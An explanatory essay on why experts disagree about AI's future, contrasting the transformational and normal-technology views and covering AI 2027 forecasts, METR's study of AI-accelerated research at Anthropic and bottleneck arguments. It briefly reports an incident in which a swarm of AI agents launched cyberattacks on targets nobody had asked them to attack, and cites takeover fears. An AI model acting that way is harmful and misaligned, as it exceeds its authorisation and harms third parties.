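# Why experts disagree about the future of AI: empirical evidence or views of technological change

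## What experts disagree about

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much it will change the world. Some expect a break in human history, perhaps within a few years. Others look at the same systems and expect something more like electrification, a very large change that spreads over decades as societies adapt to it. Governments need to know which group is right, but they have mostly relied on AI experts for the answer, which is difficult when the experts disagree.

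Experts appeared to agree in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

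Thirteen days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) repeated the warning in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*. He told reporters that the developers of generative AI, "these scientists and experts", had declared it an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He did not name the statement, but Massoud (2023), reporting for The National, connected his remarks to it. Guterres paraphrased it loosely, since the signatories had listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without claiming that the two risks were equally large, though the Center's own headline, "on Scale with Nuclear War", came close to that claim.

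Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also object that Guterres's speech presented the signatories' message as the uniform assessment of experts, when experts were deeply divided. This is a little harsh, since he spent most of his remarks on the harm that online hate and lies were already doing. Still, he did not tell listeners that other experts thought the warning misplaced. In September 2023, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* described "battles among deeply divided factions", some worried about far-future risks and others about existing chatbots and faked videos.

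### The split in 2026

Experts still disagreed after three more years of progress. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, started a public quarrel by asking his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

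Within days, other executives disagreed over the call for a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to make its own models safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, thought market forces were sufficient. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it.

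eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes three camps. The "doomers" include Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The opposing camp, the accelerationists, includes the investor Marc Andreessen and regards technological advance as inevitable and good. Most of the big technology companies are in a cautious middle camp. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is listed with the accelerationists because he has spent years dismissing his co-winners' warnings as overblown.

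This map shows reasonably well who wants AI companies held back, but it is a much worse guide to what people expect AI to do. Amodei, the leading industry "doomer", believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) even warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Some of his supposed allies think he is barely worried at all. In November he offered, as a first experiment, to keep each new frontier model away from AI research for 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the sane thing is to stop.

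Some people do not appear on the AFP map. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides, and its illustration includes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once worked at Google. Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* and asked whether the story of a godlike machine that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and consolidating power. A scale from doom to boom is of little use to someone who suspects that it is.

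Bill Gates and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagree about the dangers of AI and, more basically, about what kind of technology it is. In *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show podcast from 29 September, Gates argued that alarm about AI had not gone far enough. He expected catastrophic cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass job loss unless governments act. Ten days later, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an episode of the same podcast, Narayanan argued that AI resembles past revolutionary technologies closely enough for people to use them as a guide.

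### Whether, how soon, and for good or ill

Experts tend to argue about several questions at once: whether AI will transform society, how soon, and whether the result will be good or bad.

The forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the debate into three camps, doomers, boosters and realists, and says that on almost every important issue two of them agree against the third. Doomers and realists both see serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters both think existential risk should not be a big worry now. Doomers and boosters are the loudest opponents in the debate, but they agree that AI is progressing extremely quickly and that something like *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could arrive within a few years, which realists reject. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions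 vary.

That premise has to come first. Extinction would be a transformation of society, and so would an age of abundance. Anyone who asks which of the two AI will bring has already assumed that it will bring something on that scale. A person who doubts the assumption cannot pick an answer without giving the doubt up. Fisher and Severini, who trace the dispute largely to beliefs about technology and history, call the question of transformation "analytically prior" for this reason, and complain that it routinely drops out of sight behind the more gripping argument about existential risk. (Ordinary harms are another matter. A faked video can ruin someone's life whether or not AI transforms anything.)

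Experts also disagree about timing, and people who are equally sure of a transformation can be decades apart on its date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Amodei worried in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The date also affects whether things go well. Amodei argues for slowing down because even an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore argues that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. On his view, whether AI turns out well or badly is partly a question about choices and only partly a forecast.

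Whether AI will transform society at all is also partly a question of timing. Electricity transformed society by any ordinary standard, but it took decades. If a change that slow counts, many sceptics also expect AI to be transformative, and the disagreement seems to disappear. It returns when the question is whether AI will change society *faster and more deeply* than electricity did. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar point from the sceptical side in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where he says that the strongest arguments against an imminent upheaval are about its speed and scale, not its direction.

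### Two views of the technology

The *transformational view* is that AI will change society faster and more deeply than any earlier technology, for better or worse. Many people who hold this view expect the change to come through *superintelligence*, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain.

People who hold the *normal-technology view* expect AI to have large effects that arrive gradually, as the effects of electricity and the internet did. They consider AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that the whole economy uses and that leads to many further inventions.

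Williams breaks an especially confident version of the transformational view into steps. The first is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. This feedback loop soon produces superintelligence, which transforms the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Each later step could fail even if the one before it succeeds. For example, AI might speed up AI research but still run into limits short of superintelligence, and a superintelligent system might still have to wait for factories, clinical trials or permits.

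Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor named the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity as a normal technology, and they oppose treating AI as something like a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also observed that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, which would explain some of the confusion.

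A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main question, and Narayanan has come close to naming one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". This is an imperfect test, because he also thinks that even recursive self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, since the bottlenecks lie outside the AI laboratory.

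Much of the autumn's argument was nevertheless about this crux. Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no runaway growth in AI capability is imminent. Smith (2026), who had published Naam's essay on his blog, came to doubt in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that people worried about AI safety should be discussing intelligence explosions at all.

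### Facts, words and readings of history

Disagreements about AI also differ in what it would take to end them.

An *empirical* disagreement is one that data could settle. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. One did in July 2025, which showed that those who had thought it likely were right, whatever their theory of history. Williams counts the episode in favour of the people he calls "crazy", but he remains sceptical of their larger story. He wrote in the same week that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

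In a *conceptual* disagreement, the parties mean different things by a word. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry. That same month, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", in a post that Narayanan quoted with approval. The two statements probably don't contradict each other. Amodei was writing about AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, which can increase while people still run the research, whereas OpenAI was writing about a process that runs without people. More data on how the companies work would not clear up the apparent contradiction for a reader who had missed the word "fully".

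The term "AGI" causes the same problem, since two people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Fisher and Severini use the term loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". By that definition, AGI had arguably arrived by late 2026, when AI systems were proving famous theorems and writing software. The same systems might not qualify under a definition that requires *most* cognitive tasks.

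A *philosophical* disagreement is harder to resolve, because the parties differ over what counts as evidence, or over how history works. Anthropic published a chart that grades, by level, how far AI has taken over tasks in its development work. One level was climbing towards 100%, and some readers took this as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan disagreed, recalling that a year earlier many people had expected software output to explode and software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies then reached that point, but they still needed engineers and shipped software only moderately faster. He does not treat this precedent as a guarantee, but he thinks it should be the "default expectation" for AI research too. On this view, people would keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and their pace would limit overall progress.

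Here the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. The Anthropic chart would still fit both readings if its line reached 100%, because Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks would bring no sudden break.

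How people interpret such a chart depends heavily on their *priors*, meaning how probable they thought a claim was before seeing the evidence. Williams starts with a low prior, on the principle that crazy things rarely happen and that the largest and fastest transformation in human history would be very crazy. Someone who starts with a higher prior, perhaps because AI has already beaten so many expectations, can take the same chart as confirmation without making a reasoning error.

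A measure of the pace of AI progress should be better evidence than a chart of tasks, but benchmarks may not provide one. Williams reports that in November 2026 the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is evidence against the view that AI would make little difference to AI research. But Narayanan had argued in September that true progress, unlike the productivity of individual researchers, can be measured only in retrospect. If Narayanan is right, current benchmark scores can't show how fast AI is truly progressing.

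## The case that AI will break with the history of technology

People who hold the transformational view usually accept that steam power, electricity and the internet took decades to change societies. They think AI will be different because it can do the work that produces new technology, including better AI. As Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, cars changed the world, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets".

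The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on people to think of them, try them out and persuade others to adopt them. Few people have ever been good at this, and each takes decades to raise and train. If software could do the same work, a company could make a thousand copies of it in an afternoon. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who writes for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argues that even without superintelligence people would face minds as capable as the brightest humans, "operating many times faster than us and mass-produceable at will". On this view, the slow transitions of the past are a poor guide to a world where humans no longer do all the inventing and adapting.

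### From coal to the intelligence explosion

The idea is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled, and he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. According to Fisher and Severini, he later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar remark in conversation, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Von Neumann thought technology was speeding up so much that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

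Adams and von Neumann were describing a trend, and trends can stop. The projected rise to infinity did not happen in 2025. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual task, he reasoned, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Those machines would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement.

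Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, combined these ideas in a 1993 paper for NASA. He expected humanity to be carried past the singularity by accelerating technological progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since the first to build superintelligent machines would gain so much that nothing would deter people from trying. Good's argument would survive even if Adams's long acceleration turned out to be an illusion, because it needs only one machine that is good enough at designing machines. The forecasts of the 2020s rely mostly on Good's mechanism, with competition to explain why nobody stops.

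Vinge was also very sure that the singularity was coming. In 1983 he had written that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about, but that this was "not important" because it would happen anyway. Fisher and Severini call this view *strong* transformationalism, and they count Ray Kurzweil, who traces accelerating growth back to the Big Bang, as its most ambitious defender. The *weak* version treats a transformation as probable. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

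The strong version is hard to refute, but that is no reason to believe it. If the process doesn't matter, no failed technology can count against the strong version. The weak version can turn out wrong, and the best-known recent forecast relies on it.

### The causal chain in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. They predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI.

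In the scenario Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to make a substantial difference. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so this already helps the company that owns the agents. AI then takes over the rest of the research, including choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. After that, progress speeds up sharply because each generation of AI does more of the work on the next. In the scenario, AI passes the best programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then reaches superintelligence, all within months.

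The final step in the argument is that the new systems remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Without this step, AI could improve very fast and still spread as slowly as electricity did. Alexander argues that only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI at first, not the whole economy. AI companies face little regulation and start using their own latest models at once. When they have superintelligence, they can use it to remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Alexander admits that robots and factories face more barriers, but he doesn't think these are insurmountable.

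There is less evidence for the later steps in this chain. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 458* that the AI model Claude was writing most of the company's code by May 2026. No one has yet observed whether a superintelligence could reduce bureaucratic delays.

Optimists and pessimists can accept every step of this argument. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises, but only the second is hopeful. Clark finds it plausible that AI could "kill every single person on the planet", yet he also considers building it one of the best ways for the species to advance. He compares a self-improving AI to a 3D printer that can print its own, finer print head, and in May he thought such a system could exist within two years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much the same argument and fears that everyone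 would probably end up dead.

### How the dates have moved

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, said its timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. The year 2027 was only the most likely single year, and the authors added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to say so.

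The medians then moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the three wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

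In 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. One of its main measures was METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

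| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The group added another method in August, and its simplest form is easy to do by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the *extra* speed doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automatic at about 20 times normal speed. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. The inputs are much shakier than the arithmetic. As the AI Futures Project explained, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about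 four times in April, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2 times. (METR thought its own figure too low, since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.)

The group's latest statement, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came on 10 November, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is harder than the automated coder and is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, though the group wants companies to slow it.

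METR's estimates implied that AI had already sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied a less than 4% chance of this happening by November. The group had also judged in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but by November it calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the group made its biggest mistake in December 2025, when it lowered its estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated.

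These are weak transformational claims in Fisher and Severini's sense, and people can doubt them without dismissing them. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is late by this group's standards, but they agreed that either probability is high enough to require a plan. Others have moved towards Kokotajlo's view. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

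### Alexander's reply to the normal-technology essay

In the summer of 2025 Alexander wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He disputes six of their theses, but calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". His team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models would make any calculation of AI's limits irrelevant. He therefore writes that the strongest reply he can offer is everything the group has published.

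This makes it hard to reconcile the two sides on particular points. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis or which prisoners will reoffend, and found that adoption lags decades behind invention. Alexander doesn't really dispute the record, but he thinks it applies to a different kind of product, which institutions had to buy, install and train people to use, whereas people can simply start talking to a chatbot. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argues that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious.

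Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Alexander replies that hours are a bad measure, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. He is right, but a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still sees patients one at a time. His figures show that AI spreads quickly between people, but not how much it changes what they get done.

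They also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the need for safety at every stage. Alexander points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He concludes that the limit is how much data AI needs to learn, and that this could improve. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners seem to have most of the physical skill already, so much of it may come from evolution. That is a good objection to the driving example, but it doesn't show that AI has to remain a slow learner.

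Alexander also rejects the idea that policymakers should give less weight to "speculative" risks. He recalls that in early March 2020 a COVID pandemic was speculative too, and that the people who extrapolated the growth in cases were right. He admits that this is one example and that other scares, including the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. He argues that someone who is very uncertain shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

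The two sides are closer on self-improvement than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of AI research gradually, without a single moment when everything changes. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. The face of Mount Everest is continuous too, he writes, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". He calls the speed of AI research the key point of disagreement and complains that their essay treats it as a side issue.

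### Whether thinking is the bottleneck

To find out whether an idea for training AI works, someone has to train a model with it, which takes time and computing power (*compute*). If companies run short of compute for experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on its Anthropic study, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how AI could speed up research despite this. Her simple model gives labour and compute equal importance:

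speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same, four times the labour gives twice the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times. The shortage of compute raises the labour needed for each doubling, but it never stops progress. This result depends on the square-root formula, which assumes that extra labour always helps. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers would be useless once all the machines were busy.

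Cotra then uses the model to work backwards from the pace of progress to the amount of labour. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times, because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Squaring this gives four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the true figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

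She finds the match surprisingly close, but I would not put much weight on it, since staff are poor judges of their own speed-up.

 

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the framing was a problem, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

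METR's November study is much better evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and compute and staffing records, and interviewing about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The near-doubling they found applies to well-defined tasks, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the limit to well-defined tasks, which matters because much real research has no clear answer to check against. The estimate is also imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

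Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

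METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments also use compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. His formula resembles Cotra's, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. When he accounts for the likely growth in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, the acceleration is real, but sustaining it will require factories to make many more chips.

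The forecasters also allow for some bottlenecks. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time needed to retrain AI with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, also added a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months. "AI as Normal Technology", by contrast, describes a timescale of decades.

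Clark says that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, people there spend more of their time checking it, and that often "it is the humans that are slowing them down". He wants to work out how people can productively get out of the way. Narayanan could cite the same bottleneck as evidence for his own view.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears more directly on the objection than any other, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of the bottlenecks, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

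## The case that AI will follow earlier general-purpose technologies

METR's study of Anthropic measured how fast AI is improving. People who hold the normal-technology view can accept much of that evidence because they doubt that the speed of improvement determines how soon societies change. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact" and expect the slow steps to come after the capabilities are developed. They therefore forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if models keep improving quickly.

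The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. It presents the prediction as a median outcome and gives no probabilities. The prescription makes the view harder to test. If AI took over work very fast because nobody tried to stop it, the prediction would be wrong, but the advice might still have been good.

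Calling AI a "normal" technology has caused confusion because the word doesn't make clear how large a change to expect. Zuckerman (2025) wrote in Prospect that electricity and the internet never required "a thoroughgoing overhaul of our laws, economies and politics". A year later, however, Narayanan said in Seoul that AI is transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that electric factories had needed new labour laws.

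*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it, and that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology rather than the technology itself. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it weakens the forecast much less, because the forecast is mostly about timing.

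### From a method to a changed workplace

Economists and sociologists usually separate the development of a technology from its *diffusion*, meaning its spread and the changes in skills, organisations and laws needed to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor split each in two, giving four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's usual example is software engineering.

The method here is a language model that can write code. Progress at this stage is fast, but researchers tend to work on the same few ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers are worse than other scientists at finding new ones. Models also have little left to learn from the internet. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that AI now has to learn by doing, so developers can't improve their systems much further until people use them.

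Programmers use language models through products such as coding agents, and the main obstacle in building these products is reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team at Princeton found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined could distinguish between these two kinds of agent. When the team measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

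Early adoption can go only as fast as people learn to use the technology. Many programmers began by "vibe coding", which means describing what they want and accepting what the AI writes. They found this a poor way to build software that other people depend on, and worked out more careful methods. The need for safety slows this stage further where mistakes are dangerous.

Adaptation is the last and slowest stage, because organisations, professions and laws have to change. Narayanan speculates that teams might one day have software made just for them, perhaps without any software companies. He thinks adaptation takes decades, as it did when factories switched to electricity, and that it has not really started even in software.

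Narayanan uses software engineering to explain why even a brilliant coding agent may not change much by itself. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job, so if AI made it instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are growing as coding gets easier. But the 1.5 figure would no longer hold if an agent could also talk to customers and answer for its own work.

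### Limits outside the machine

The four stages rest on the claim that AI has its effects, good and bad, when people deploy it. A model that has been developed but not deployed doesn't cure anyone or put anyone out of work. Employers, courts and regulators therefore have many chances to shape AI's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people needn't worry so much about the speed of development.

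This is less reassuring about AI companies, which immediately use new models in their own research. That counts as deployment, but it avoids most of the delays in the later stages. Alexander's argument that only a few organisations need to adopt AI at first relies on avoiding those delays in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so better technical design can't remove them. A new drug needs clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In law, AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, which has created more work for lawyers. No system, however intelligent, could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast.

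Some of these limits are much harder to overcome than others. No intelligence could predict the weather far ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. A clinical trial takes years partly because bodies respond slowly, but AI might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail. Air traffic control is out of date for political reasons, but governments sometimes act quickly in a crisis. The argument is strongest where progress depends on information that only time or experiment can provide.

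Narayanan and Kapoor also think popular statistics make these limits look weaker than they are. Alexander cited doctors' heavy use of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Another of their examples supports them less clearly. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, even though most people's habits had not changed. The barrier in this case was an awkward menu, which OpenAI removed with one release.

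The most serious problem for the comparison with electricity is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do some of the adapting. An AI system might redesign the company that uses it, or make that company unnecessary. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, expects that "automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways". A firm made up of AI systems from the start would have no staff to retrain and no old routines to give up. It would still have to wait for clinical trials and building permits, but it would mostly avoid the slow human learning in Narayanan's third and fourth stages.

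Narayanan replies that a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already dystopian, whether or not the AI has good goals. He thinks governments should prevent it, and expects that to be politically difficult. But this is a reason to forbid automated firms, and it doesn't show that a country which permitted them would change slowly, so on this point his prediction depends on governments taking his advice.

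### Tools, intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that human ability is a fixed mark AI will soon pass. Narayanan says a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, though the difference lies in what they have learned and the tools they use. He sees AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes people more able. The comparison that matters to him is between AI working alone and people working with AI, and he thinks people with AI can do better.

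His slides sort tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is calculation, so a fast machine wins easily. In writing, it may not be possible to do much better than the best human work. In medical research the limit is missing knowledge, which someone has to go out and collect. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that most tasks are not like chess.

The LessWrong reply draws the opposite lesson from chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a person and a machine, arguing for years that they were stronger than the best machine alone. But by about 2013 the human partner was useless. The reply also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true "by construction", because anyone who measures people and AI together will credit every improvement in AI to the people.

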